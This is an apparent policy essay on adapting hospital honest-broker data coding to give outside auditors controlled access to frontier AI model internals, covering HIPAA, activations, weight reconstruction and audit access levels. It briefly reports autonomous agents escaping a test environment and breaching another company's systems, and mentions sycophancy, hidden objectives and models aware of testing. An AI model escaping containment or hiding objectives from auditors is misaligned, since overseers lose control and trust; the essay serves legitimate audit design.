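# Coded data and honest brokers as a model for outside access to the internals of frontier AI models

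## Coded data, honest brokers and model internals

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, consists mainly of its weights, a very large file of learned numbers. Outside auditors, meaning researchers and evaluators independent of the company that trained the model (its developer), want to study what happens inside the model as well as its answers. The developer has good reason to keep the weights private, because anyone who copies them can run the model and nobody can recall a copied file. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to the inside of models as "highly limited" and notes that even ordinary access depends on the developer's discretion.

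US health research has faced a similar conflict since the 1990s. Medical researchers need patient records, and hospitals have to protect patients' identities. At many hospitals, a neutral party called an honest broker replaces the names in the records with codes and keeps the linking key, the table that connects each code to a person. The researcher gets the coded records but never sees the key. A custodian could in principle play the same role between an auditor and a model's weights, running the auditor's queries and passing back the results. Whether this would work depends on the details of both arrangements, and the hospital version is older and better documented.

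### One hospital dataset

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) uses four sample heart patients to teach its researchers about coding data. Suppose these four patients are a researcher's whole dataset, and the researcher wants to know how old children are when surgeons treat different heart defects.

The University of Pittsburgh has run a broker service since 2003. *A Multidisciplinary Approach to Honest Broker Services for Tissue Banks* (Dhir, Patel and colleagues, 2008) describes how the service handles a request. The researcher takes the request to one of the units that hold records or specimens, such as the cancer registry or the tissue bank, and the units decide who will handle it. A broker enters the project into a tracking tool, including the fields the researcher wants and the approval number from the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on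 people. A supervisor checks the entry. Staff whose ordinary jobs give them access to clinical records then extract the relevant ones.

Next comes the coding. The broker strips out names, record numbers and other identifiers and puts a code in their place. For free-text reports, Pittsburgh uses software that gives the same person the same replacement letters throughout a report and shifts dates by an offset, so that the intervals between events survive. The linkage file goes onto a secure server. With CHOP's four patients, the result looks like this:

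| Code (in both files) | The broker keeps | The researcher receives |
|---|---|---|
| A00001 | John Fine, record 10972390, born January 1, 2000, surgery January 3, 2008 | Age 8.01, ventricular septal defect, repair |
| A00002 | Sally Smith, record 09890580, born March 2, 1985, surgery February 5, 1999 | Age 13.93, atrial septal defect, patch closure |
| A00003 | Bobby Jones, record 98098908, born April 4, 1996, surgery May 6, 1997 | Age 1.09, transposition of the great arteries, arterial switch |
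| A00004 | Allison Chen, record 83838300, born February 1, 2002, surgery December 12, 2003 | Age 1.86, hypoplastic left heart syndrome, stage 2 operation |

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether patient A00003 ever needed a second operation. The researcher sends the code and the question to the broker. The broker looks up A00003 in the linking key, checks Bobby Jones's clinical record, removes any identifying information from the answer and sends it back under the same code. The researcher gets the answer without learning the boy's name.

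Once a hospital anonymizes data by destroying the link between code and person, nobody can add later events to the record, so Dhir and colleagues regard the broker system as an improvement on anonymization. Keeping the link also makes it possible to reach patients. Very rarely, an IRB permits contact with a patient about an important finding, and the broker helps plan it. Requests at Pittsburgh grew from 148 in 2004 to 621 in the first eleven months of 2007, and the number of brokers grew from 5 to 33.

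### The Common Rule

Two sets of federal rules can apply to the researcher's file, and the file can satisfy one but not the other. The Common Rule, the shared federal policy on research with people, covers research that federal agencies conduct or support. HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, restricts what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with patient information.

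The Common Rule protects "human subjects". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator either obtains information through intervention or interaction and uses it, or obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information. Private information is identifiable if the subject's identity "is or may readily be ascertained by the investigator" or is attached to the information. The test therefore concerns the people doing the research, so it doesn't matter whether a broker could easily match A00003 to a name.

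The Department of Health and Human Services, HHS, applied this standard to coded data in guidance that its Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) issued in January 2018. OHRP calls data coded when two things are true: a number, letter or symbol has replaced the identifying information, and a key exists that can reverse the replacement. Its guidance concerns secondary research, the reuse of material that somebody collected for another purpose. Such research does not involve human subjects if it uses only coded material and the investigators cannot readily ascertain whose it is. OHRP gives three examples of what could put the identities out of their reach:

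- an agreement between the investigators and whoever holds the key, ruling out its release to them in all circumstances while the patients are alive;
- written policies of a repository or data center, approved by an IRB, with the same effect;
- some other legal requirement that forbids giving the investigators the key during the patients' lifetimes.

The time limit applies because, by definition, only a living person can be a human subject. An IRB does not have to review the agreement in the first example. For the third example, *FAQs from Applicants*, an archived National Institutes of Health page from before the 2018 rule, cites HIPAA, which forbids a hospital to disclose its means of re-identification. An institution may take a route other than these examples if it satisfies the regulations.

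A study that uses coded data can still be human-subjects research. This is the case when a researcher interviews patients for a project and then codes the transcripts, because the researcher may well remember their names. A study can also become human-subjects research later, if an investigator unexpectedly learns who a patient is or decides that it has become important to find out. Unless an exemption applies, the study then needs IRB review, and it also needs the patients' consent unless the IRB waives that requirement.

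A broker can also undo the arrangement by joining the research. OHRP counts anyone involved in conducting the research as an investigator. Supplying coded records alone does not count as involvement, but helping to study, interpret or analyze the resulting data does, and so does coauthoring the paper. Because a broker who joins the research in these ways can read the key, OHRP treats the added activities as human-subjects research.

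OHRP also recommends that each institution designate a knowledgeable person or body to decide whether a project involves human subjects, and that investigators not be allowed to decide this themselves. An investigator has an interest in finding that no review is necessary. Federal agencies must re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" with experts in data matching at least every four years, because published re-identification studies keep changing what a recipient can find out.

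### HIPAA and the three kinds of dataset

Under HIPAA, section 164.514 of title 45, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR), gives a hospital two ways to establish that data no longer identify anyone. A qualified expert can determine and document that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. Or the hospital can use the safe harbor method, which means removing eighteen listed kinds of identifier and having no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. The list includes names, record numbers, every element of a date except the year, and most geographic detail below state level.

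De-identified records may still carry a code that lets the hospital find the patient again, on two conditions. First, the code must not be derived from or related to information about the individual, and nobody must be able to translate it into an identity. Second, the hospital may not use or disclose the code for any other purpose, or disclose the mechanism for re-identification. In separate guidance on de-identification, HHS treats disclosing a code designed to enable re-identification as itself a disclosure of protected health information.

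HIPAA and the Common Rule differ on the first condition. Some hospitals make codes by hashing the medical record number, which means running it through a function whose output looks random and is hard to reverse. CHOP notes that the same patient then always gets the same code, which prevents duplicate enrollment and ensures that updates go to the right record. The Common Rule allows such a code if the investigators cannot readily trace it back to the patient, but HIPAA's safe harbor method does not, because the hospital derived the code from patient information.

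Record numbers in CHOP's example have eight digits, which allows 100 million possibilities. Anyone who knows the hash function can compute the code for each one and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the function blocks this attack, and HHS accepts keyed hashes if an expert approves the dataset and the hospital never discloses the key. CHOP suggests the simpler remedy of generating new ID numbers whenever data leave the system.

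Sally Smith's row shows how three kinds of dataset differ. In the *coded* file she is A00002, aged 13.93, with an atrial septal defect, and a key links that code to her identity. In a *limited data set* she might be B0065, with her diagnosis, full date of birth and date of operation. A limited data set leaves out sixteen kinds of direct identifier but may keep dates, towns and ZIP codes, so it remains protected health information. A hospital may release it only for research, public health or health care operations, and only under a data use agreement. The recipient promises, among other things, to report any unauthorized use, to bind its agents to the same terms, and not to identify or contact the patients. In CHOP's *de-identified* version she is B0065, aged 13.93, with no birth date and no link to the original code. HIPAA's Privacy Rule does not restrict the use or disclosure of the de-identified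 file, although HHS acknowledges that the remaining risk of identification is "not zero".

Institutions use "coded" and "de-identified" inconsistently. Harvard Graduate School of Education's *De-Identification & Coding* says that coded data is not de-identified, whereas HIPAA allows a de-identified file to carry a code. The two differ mostly because they assume different people have the key. Harvard's definition covers coded data that the investigator can link back to the source, while HIPAA's allowance covers a code that only the hospital can reverse.

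Under HIPAA, a hospital must also limit most disclosures of protected information to what the purpose reasonably requires. It may not release an entire medical record unless someone has specifically justified releasing all of it.

### Who may serve as broker

None of these federal texts sets out the broker's qualifications, so each institution sets its own. For example, Children's Wisconsin's *Honest Broker System and Honest Broker Assurance Process* (2026) requires the broker to be a neutral third party with no other part in the study and bars them from co-authoring any publication from it. The broker must already have access to the data through their job or an agreement with the data holder. Before serving, they must complete an orientation with the hospital's research protection or compliance staff, who confirm at each new request that the broker has completed it.

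The broker also signs a form. In Children's Wisconsin's *Honest Broker Assurance Statement* (2026), the broker declares that they have no reporting relationship with anyone on the research team and promises never to give the team information that would identify a patient. The researcher must submit the project and receive a written determination before starting. The research protection and corporate compliance offices can review the project while it runs.

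Under the hospital's guidance, researchers cannot use brokers for studies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, because the agency requires IRB review even for leftover specimens without identifiers. The hospital also warns researchers to think carefully before choosing a broker, because in some past studies the arrangement prevented investigators from going back to patients or their records for more data.

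These brokers are "neutral" in the narrow sense that they are independent of the research team. The Wisconsin broker will usually be a hospital employee. At UW Medicine in Seattle, ITHS's *Adopting the ‘Honest Broker’ System* places the broker either inside the hospital system or at a contractor bound to it. This makes sense in a hospital, because the institution already knows every patient's name and the main danger is that a researcher learns one. But it gives little protection against an institution that wants a study to find nothing.

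Supervision of brokers varies considerably between institutions. UW Medicine has required since July 2025 that a broker pull every research dataset drawn from its clinical data, and its compliance program checks the records of these pulls and makes spot checks. Advocate Health (2025) certifies brokers through an approval committee and requires annual education, an attestation and a report of the year's activities. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, by contrast, dropped its application, certification and audit process in November 2021 and now relies on a signed attestation. Institutions also differ on what brokers may supply. Advocate Health's *Do you pull Epic data for research* (2026) lets brokers supply fully identified records when a project has approval for them, which the Wisconsin form forbids.

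A broker can be software. In *Establishing the role of honest broker*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2015) compared ten institutions and found that nine relied on software and only Pittsburgh employed certified people. Their own hospital, Asan Medical Center in Seoul, runs a system with three levels of disclosure. At the first, a researcher enters search conditions and sees only the number of matching patients. The second shows de-identified charts. The third allows downloads, which the researcher must link to an approved study. The system logs all access, and human brokers check the logs for violations.

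### Weights, activations and levels of access

The AI half of the comparison needs some vocabulary. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. In simplified form, a layer computes

h′ = f(W h + b)

where h is the incoming list, W is a table of weights, b is a further set of learned numbers that also belong to the weights, and f is a fixed function. Real layers are more elaborate, and some of them mix information between tokens, but the pattern holds. The intermediate results, h and h′, are the model's activations. The weights stay the same for every text once training ends, while the activations are new each time.

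After the last layer, the model has one output score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where zᵢ is the score of token i. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. An ordinary user sees only the tokens it picked.

A gradient measures how fast a number the model computes, such as the score of one token, changes with each weight or activation. Developers train models with gradients, and auditors can use them to trace which parts of a model or a prompt drive an answer. Developers are careful with gradients because they can reveal weights, as in the simple case of a single unit with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −0.2. Its output is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.2) = 0.4. Raising the first input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.005, so the gradient with respect to that input is 0.5, which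 is the first weight. A real model has many layers, so its weights can't be read off this directly, but results computed from weights still carry information about them.

Model internals are the weights and everything computed from them during a run. Writers on auditing sort access to them into levels, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses three. With black-box access, an auditor can send queries and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities behind an output. White-box access is full access, including activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). The definitions come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

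Even the step from black-box to grey-box access changes what an auditor can measure. Suppose a model begins its reply to a prompt with a particular dangerous token once in a thousand tries. An auditor who sees only outputs needs about a thousand samples, on average, to observe it once, and many more to estimate the rate. An auditor who sees the output scores can read the probability from a single run.

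The term "grey-box access" has no settled meaning. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, it can consist of seeing a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, while white-box access includes the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has server logs, system prompts and records of an agent's actions but cannot see the model's internals. An agreement that promised an auditor "grey-box access" without defining the term could mean either.

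Developers most fear white-box access in the usual sense, because it can give an auditor the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) adds a level just below it, "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor indirectly run arbitrary processes on a model without copying its parameters. The auditor could read activations at any layer or compute gradients while the weights stayed on machines that someone else controlled.

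## What corresponds to the dataset and what to the key

Some medical researchers already study health datasets remotely under privacy protection, by submitting code and receiving the results. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, suggests that outsiders could study a model in much the same way. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) compares the problems of data privacy and AI governance, and finds outside scrutiny of a model most similar to federated learning, in which the analysis goes to the data and the data stay with their owner. Tinfoil (2026) describes an audit in a secure enclave as a clean room, where two parties bring private material, run an agreed computation and take away only the results. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents should stay hidden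 even from the machine's operator.

No published work seems to use an honest broker for model weights. Data trusts, in which trustees manage data on other people's behalf, are similar, but *Essential requirements for establishing and operating data trusts* (2020) concerns health data. Proposals for AI audits more often borrow from other fields. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points to onsite evaluations in nuclear power, and *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* points to the secure rooms that intelligence agencies use. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers as a possible template the board that inspects and disciplines the auditors of US public companies.

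So nobody has settled which part of an AI audit corresponds to which part of a hospital's file. At least three matchings are possible:

| | Protected original | What the outsider receives | Key | Re-identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Bobby Jones's chart | Row A00003 | Table linking A00003 to Bobby Jones | Learning that A00003 is Bobby Jones |
| Measurement matching | The weights | Activations, scores and other results | No separate key | Rebuilding the weights |
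| Encryption matching | The usable weights | The encrypted weights | The decryption key | Decrypting the weights |
| Pseudonym matching | The model under its real name | Results labeled "model K" | List linking K to a name, version and layers | Working out which model K is |

### Measurements as coded data

Treating the measurements as the dataset comes closest to what auditors want, because it gives them data to study. The custodian runs the auditor's texts through the model and returns the resulting numbers, each labeled with a query code. If the auditor later wants the activations at another layer for query 17, the custodian runs the same text again, much as the hospital's broker looked up patient A00003.

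The broker needed only a small table to find the right chart, and could lock that table away for the rest of the study. But a custodian has no such table and needs the model's weights for every query, so the weights are both the record and the key.

Applied to a model, the Common Rule's "readily ascertain" test is whether a particular auditor could readily rebuild the weights from the results released to them. In the two-weight unit described earlier, infinitely many pairs of weights fit a single output of 0.4, but two outputs can be enough to work out both weights. A frontier model has vastly more weights, so a table of a thousand average scores would leave an auditor far from working them out, and such a release could pass. Full gradients for millions of queries might not. The result depends on the particular release and auditor, so "activations" can't pass or fail as a category.

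HIPAA is stricter, because it forbids codes derived from patient information. If activations are treated as the codes and weights as the patient information, the comparison fails this condition, because a model computes every activation from its weights. CHOP could replace its hashed record numbers with randomly generated ones, but a custodian can't do the same with activations, because an auditor would learn nothing from random numbers.

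This failure matters less than it seems to, because HIPAA applies the condition only to the code, A00003, and not to the age and diagnosis in the same row, which are also information about the patient. In an audit, the code could be "query 17", which would easily pass. The activation is the content of the record, and content falls under HIPAA's two general methods of de-identification. The safe harbor method, which removes eighteen listed identifiers, has no counterpart here because nobody has a list of features to strip from an activation so that it no longer reveals weights. That leaves the second method, in which an expert determines that the risk is very small.

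The remaining conditions on codes give mixed results if one applies them to the measurements themselves:

- *Nobody can translate the code into an identity.* This depends on how much the custodian releases. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat activations as sensitive to the extent that someone could use them to reconstruct the model. They also note that output scores can reveal the size of a model's hidden layers.
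- *The hospital does not use or disclose the code for any other purpose.* A custodian can promise this for its own results, but developers sometimes release similar numbers to customers. Shevlane mentions that OpenAI began to offer users of GPT-3 embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text. An auditor could combine these with the results of an audit.
- *The hospital does not disclose the mechanism for re-identification.* For patients the mechanism is the linking key. For weights, much of it is published mathematics, which nobody can withhold. A custodian could still hide the model's architecture, the plan of its layers, at some cost to the audit.

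The approach in HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) would suit a model. The guidance gives the expert considerable freedom and sets no numerical threshold for a "very small" risk. Some experts put an expiry date on their determinations because computing power and the supply of other data change. An expert who approves several releases to one recipient must make sure that the recipient cannot combine them to defeat the protection.

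The way experts estimate the risk of re-identifying people would suit model access less well. According to the guidance, linkage requires data that single someone out, another source that contains names, and a way to relate the two. Experts therefore look at what sources exist and how easily a recipient could get them. In the guidance's example, voter registration records were free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same health data could be riskier in North Carolina. Someone trying to reconstruct a model's weights doesn't need a source of names, because the released results are computed from the weights. An expert on models would therefore have to limit what the results contain, regardless of what other sources are available.

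*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a system along these lines. A standard interface would expose analytical signals but not raw weights, and controls on what leaves the system would limit how much anyone could extract. The paper finds that the underlying hardware is ready for production, but the interface is only a design and still has to be built and tested.

### Encrypted weights as coded data

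If a developer gave an auditor an encrypted file and left the decryption key with the custodian, the auditor could do nothing with the file. This makes the encryption matching less useful, even though it seems neater because it has a real key.

Coded patient records are useful without the key, but encrypted model weights are not. From CHOP's four rows, the researcher can calculate that the children were 6.2 years old on average at surgery, and knowing their names would not make that average more accurate. Suppose that a simple encryption adds the secret numbers 7.3 and −4.1 to the unit's weights of 0.5 and −0.2. The auditor receives 7.8 and −4.3. For inputs 2 and 3, these give an output of 2.7 instead of the correct 0.4. Real encryption scrambles a file differently, but it also prevents anyone without the key from getting the model's correct outputs.

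An audit therefore has to use the key. Irregular, a security company, explains that a model in an enclave runs on unencrypted weights, which the enclave hides from the outside. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, so in principle the weights need not be decrypted. But Bluemke and colleagues point out that it needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. Even then, somebody with the key must decrypt the results before the auditor can read them.

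The keys also differ in how much they unlock. A linking key has one row per patient, so the broker can answer a question about Bobby Jones without looking up Sally Smith's identity, whereas a decryption key unlocks the whole model. Even if a developer encrypted each layer under its own key, running the complete model would require all of them.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) offers useful terms for the difference between the two matchings. *Input privacy* means that someone can process information without seeing it. *Output privacy* means that the recipient of a result cannot work backward to the input. Encryption provides input privacy, and keeping the encrypted file apart from its key makes the weights harder to steal. Hospital coding mainly serves output privacy, since the risk is what the researcher can infer from the file. A custodian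 needs both, because even perfect encryption of the weights would not stop results from revealing them.

### Model K

In the pseudonym matching, the custodian hides which model the auditor is studying. The auditor gets full results for "model K", with coded version numbers and layer labels, and the custodian keeps the list that decodes them.

US law has a precedent for hiding an institution in this way. Hospitals can report errors to patient safety organizations, which pool the reports so that others can learn from them. Someone studying how surgical errors happen doesn't need to know which hospital made which error. The federal regulation in FindLaw's *Nonidentification of patient safety work product* sets the same conditions for codes that identify the hospital or person behind a report as HIPAA sets for codes that identify patients.

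The same could hold for some research on AI. HHS defines research as systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A study of whether one lie-detection method works on ten different models would fit that description, and replacing the models' names with codes would do it little harm. But an audit produces a finding about one model, and that finding is of little use to customers or regulators who can't tell which model it concerns.

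Secrecy about names would also let a developer choose which results to link to a named model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a frontier lab that tested 27 private variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer. If each of 27 variants had an independent one-in-ten chance of passing an audit, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94 percent. A developer that controlled the list of codes could then name a variant that passed and leave the other 26 identified only by letters.

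Bucknall and colleagues propose codes for nearly the opposite purpose, since everyone needs to see the link between code and product. Developers have an incentive to swap versions between an audit and commercial release, so each version could carry an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about how the model works. Evaluators could then confirm that the version they tested is the one on sale. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that disclosing the IDs more widely may help build trust, and Bluemke and colleagues similarly suggest a trusted registry of models, audits and findings.

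A code name would do little to hide the identity of a model already on the market, because an auditor could send the same prompts to the coded model and to every public model and compare the answers. It might hide the identity of an unreleased model, but those are the models the public has the fewest other ways of learning about.

Coding the layer labels would also make some audits harder. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's outputs and activations, to detect when a developer cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input instead of its real response to a query. Across 1,500 small models, early hidden layers helped most. An auditor given shuffled labels would first have to work out which layers were early.

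### Differences under every matching

Bucknall and colleagues give a definition that helps to explain why coding works so well in hospitals. Let P_M be the information that a model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. A privacy problem exists when the two sets overlap:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

In CHOP's example, the researcher needs ages and diagnoses and the hospital has to hide names, so there is little overlap and the broker can separate the two. In a model, the activations are both what the researcher needs and what has to be hidden, and the useful part can't be separated from the sensitive part.

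An audit can also have a second overlap, between what the evaluator wants to keep private (P_E) and what the owner requires from the evaluator (R_M). Evaluators want to hide their test questions because a developer could train a model on them. Developers want assurance that evaluators are staying within agreed bounds, and may want to watch them. Bucknall and colleagues call it a mutual privacy problem when both overlaps exist. The heart researcher has no comparable reason to hide a question from the broker.

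A health dataset is usually a finished file, which an expert can examine before release. Auditors of a model choose each query in light of earlier answers, which makes small answers more revealing. If a weight could take a million values and each yes-or-no question halved the range, twenty answers would locate it. In lie-detection experiments, Goyal and colleagues gave simulated auditors between 100 and 3,000 queries per language model. A custodian might therefore have to judge a long series of answers together.

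Health rules cover repeated releases. In an example from HHS, one file has detailed locations and five-year age bands, while another has rough locations and ages in days, and the expert checks that nobody can merge them. The expert can compare those two files directly, but nobody can list an adaptive auditor's queries in advance. The search system at Asan Medical Center is a closer parallel, because researchers there choose their own search conditions and get a count for each search.

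The protected parties differ even more than the data. A patient cannot control the study or alter the researcher's file, whereas a developer owns the model, usually runs the machines, and may have things it would rather an auditor not find. Bucknall and colleagues observe that outside evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline. They also warn that a badly designed legal mandate could tip the imbalance in evaluators' favor and leave models insecure.

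One recent investigation shows how much control a developer can have over outside access. It followed an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Restrictions of this kind protect patients' confidentiality in a hospital, but here they also protected the organization under investigation.

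An auditor therefore has to doubt the evidence in a way the heart researcher doesn't. Whoever stores a piece of information can change it before sending it, and the recipient cannot tell, which Bluemke and colleagues call the edit problem. Besides keeping the weights secret, a custodian would have to prove which model it ran and that it returned the true results.

Outside access can still put weaker parties at risk. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) lists security risks to developers separately from privacy risks to people whose data an evaluation might reveal, such as loan applicants in a test for discrimination. Such an audit might need an ordinary honest broker for the applicants' records as well as a custodian for the weights.

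The harm from a failure also differs. If someone identifies two of CHOP's four patients, only those two are harmed. Half of a weights file does not work as half a model, so a small leak may do no damage. But a thief with a complete copy has a working system, including any dangerous abilities, and can train it further to remove its safeguards.

The copy doesn't have to be exact, either. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists "capability reconstruction" as a risk separate from model theft, and weaponization as a possible outcome. Health experts can protect a patient by leaving some doubt about whose record it is. Under k-anonymity, a method that HHS describes, each released record must fit at least k people, and a recipient who has narrowed a record to two people still doesn't know which one it belongs to. But a thief whose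 weights are all very slightly wrong may have a model that works almost as well as the original.

### What carries over

The comparison is strongest for the people and their duties, which depend less on the kind of data. Adding an overseer normally creates another party who could misuse what they know, which Trask, Bluemke and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. Health research reduces this problem by keeping the broker out of the research, and a custodian could likewise run queries without interpreting the answers.

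Older proposals for AI audits had one party act as both custodian and auditor. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes an auditor who sees restricted information and then vouches for a developer's claims or releases the information in anonymized or aggregated form. If a separate custodian handled the restricted information, the auditor would no longer need to see it. Bucknall and colleagues consider a neutral intermediary who can see the whole evaluation and pass the relevant information to each side. They expect this to be politically difficult because developers would have to give up some control.

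Two trials suggest that the separation is workable. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes one in which the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used public stand-ins for a secret biology dataset and a private model. Once both were in an enclave, the evaluation took under two hours. A later pilot by Trask, Messing and colleagues used a proprietary Google model and unpublished test prompts, and neither side saw the other's material. Both trials produced benchmark results, so neither tested whether an auditor could safely receive activations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that academics agree secure infrastructure can support deeper access, but that current practice falls short of what is possible.

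The written ban on releasing the key also transfers. An audit agreement could rule out giving the auditor the weights, however alarming the findings. The health-data ban lasts for the patients' lifetimes, but a model has no comparable lifetime, so the parties would have to choose when the ban ends, such as when the developer itself publishes the weights. They could also adapt OHRP's treatment of accidental identification and require an auditor who finds that the results reveal weights to stop and report it.

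Finally, OHRP's advice against letting investigators make their own determination suits audits, because a developer has reason to find every release too risky and an auditor has reason to find every release safe. An independent expert could decide instead. HHS doesn't require its experts to hold a particular degree or certificate, but they must document their methods and results and make them available to the regulator on request. The expert would also need a standard for how much to release. HIPAA's rule is that a hospital disclose no more than the purpose reasonably requires. Similarly, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* considers giving outside researchers "minimal sufficient access". Either standard requires a precise statement of what the auditor is trying to find out.

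## Deciding what the auditor needs to see

HIPAA's limit on disclosures is called the minimum necessary standard. Under HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, a hospital can handle routine requests through a standard protocol but must review unusual ones individually, against criteria it has set. It may rely on a researcher's judgment of what is necessary if the researcher has documentation from an IRB or privacy board, but it can always decide for itself.

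For an auditor, the purpose is the question the audit has to answer. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, for example that a hiring model treats two groups equally, and decides what risk of wrongly rejecting it is acceptable. The auditor can then use statistics to work out what evidence the test needs, and therefore what access it requires.

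OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also recommends that evaluators specify the claim they are testing. Measuring the most a model can do requires a different set-up from a controlled comparison of two models. OpenAI does not try to settle how to evaluate claims about a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives people, which include some of the hardest audit questions.

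### How the case for deeper access developed

In 2023, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They found that the access researchers needed varied greatly by field. Evaluators could do much of their work by sampling replies, preferably with some fine-tuning as well. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model's internals produce its behavior, needed to read and change almost everything. But one interviewee was fairly confident that no interpretability method was yet good enough to support confident claims about safety. At that time, then, an evaluator given a model's internals would have had few reliable ways to use them.

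Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was too little for a rigorous audit. A finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't show that there are none, and training a model on the test questions can hide a flaw without fixing it. One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its users. An auditor with black-box access can only compare the answers the model gives to conservative and liberal users. If no classifier could tell from the model's internals which kind of user it was talking to, that would be stronger evidence than even-handed answers that it doesn't pander to users' politics.

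Their survey also suggests that auditors rarely need the weights file itself. Every technique they list for testing the model directly, including gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning, would work with de facto white-box access, which allows everything except copying the weights. But most of this evidence came from models whose weights were already available to researchers, and *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) found little data on how useful each style of access was in practice.

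In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level includes everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, reasoning text, checkpoints from training, a version without refusal training, and filters that the auditor can switch off | System prompt, outline of training topics, safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
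| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the auditor's data, control over sampling, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of the developer's own evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full activations, gradients and output scores, fine-tuning toward any objective, and the filters themselves | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

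The levels are an attempt to interpret the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues considered AL2 clearly feasible for companies, but classed AL3 as experimental because outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

Levels are useful for describing what an auditor received, but they are too coarse for a minimum-necessary request. An auditor who needs activations from one layer would have to ask for AL3, which also includes gradients and details of the training data. Requesting individual items would be better.

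### Five questions and the access they need

Steering, one of the kinds of access in the table below, means adding a chosen set of numbers to a model's activations while it runs, to push it toward or away from some concept. "Needed" means an auditor is unlikely to get a reliable answer without that access, and a dash means there is little reason to ask for it.

| Access | Dangerous capabilities | Suppressed capabilities | Awareness of being tested | Incompletely removed knowledge | Hidden objectives |
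|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Needed | Needed | Helps | Needed | Needed |
| Reasoning text | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Output scores | Helps | – | – | Helps | – |
| Activations | Helps | Helps | Needed | Helps | Helps |
| Steering | – | – | Helps | – | Helps |
| Gradients | Helps | – | – | Helps | – |
| Fine-tuning | Helps | Needed | Helps | Needed | – |
| Full weights | – | – | – | – | – |

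For *dangerous capabilities*, the auditor wants to know the most a model can do, and outputs can show this if the test gives the model enough resources. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An auditor running such a test might learn more from a larger token budget than from access to the model's activations.

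The auditor also needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and developers don't always supply one. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, one person reports that OpenAI gave the evaluator METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails. Another says Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had no version of Anthropic's Fable without its strict filters on AI research.

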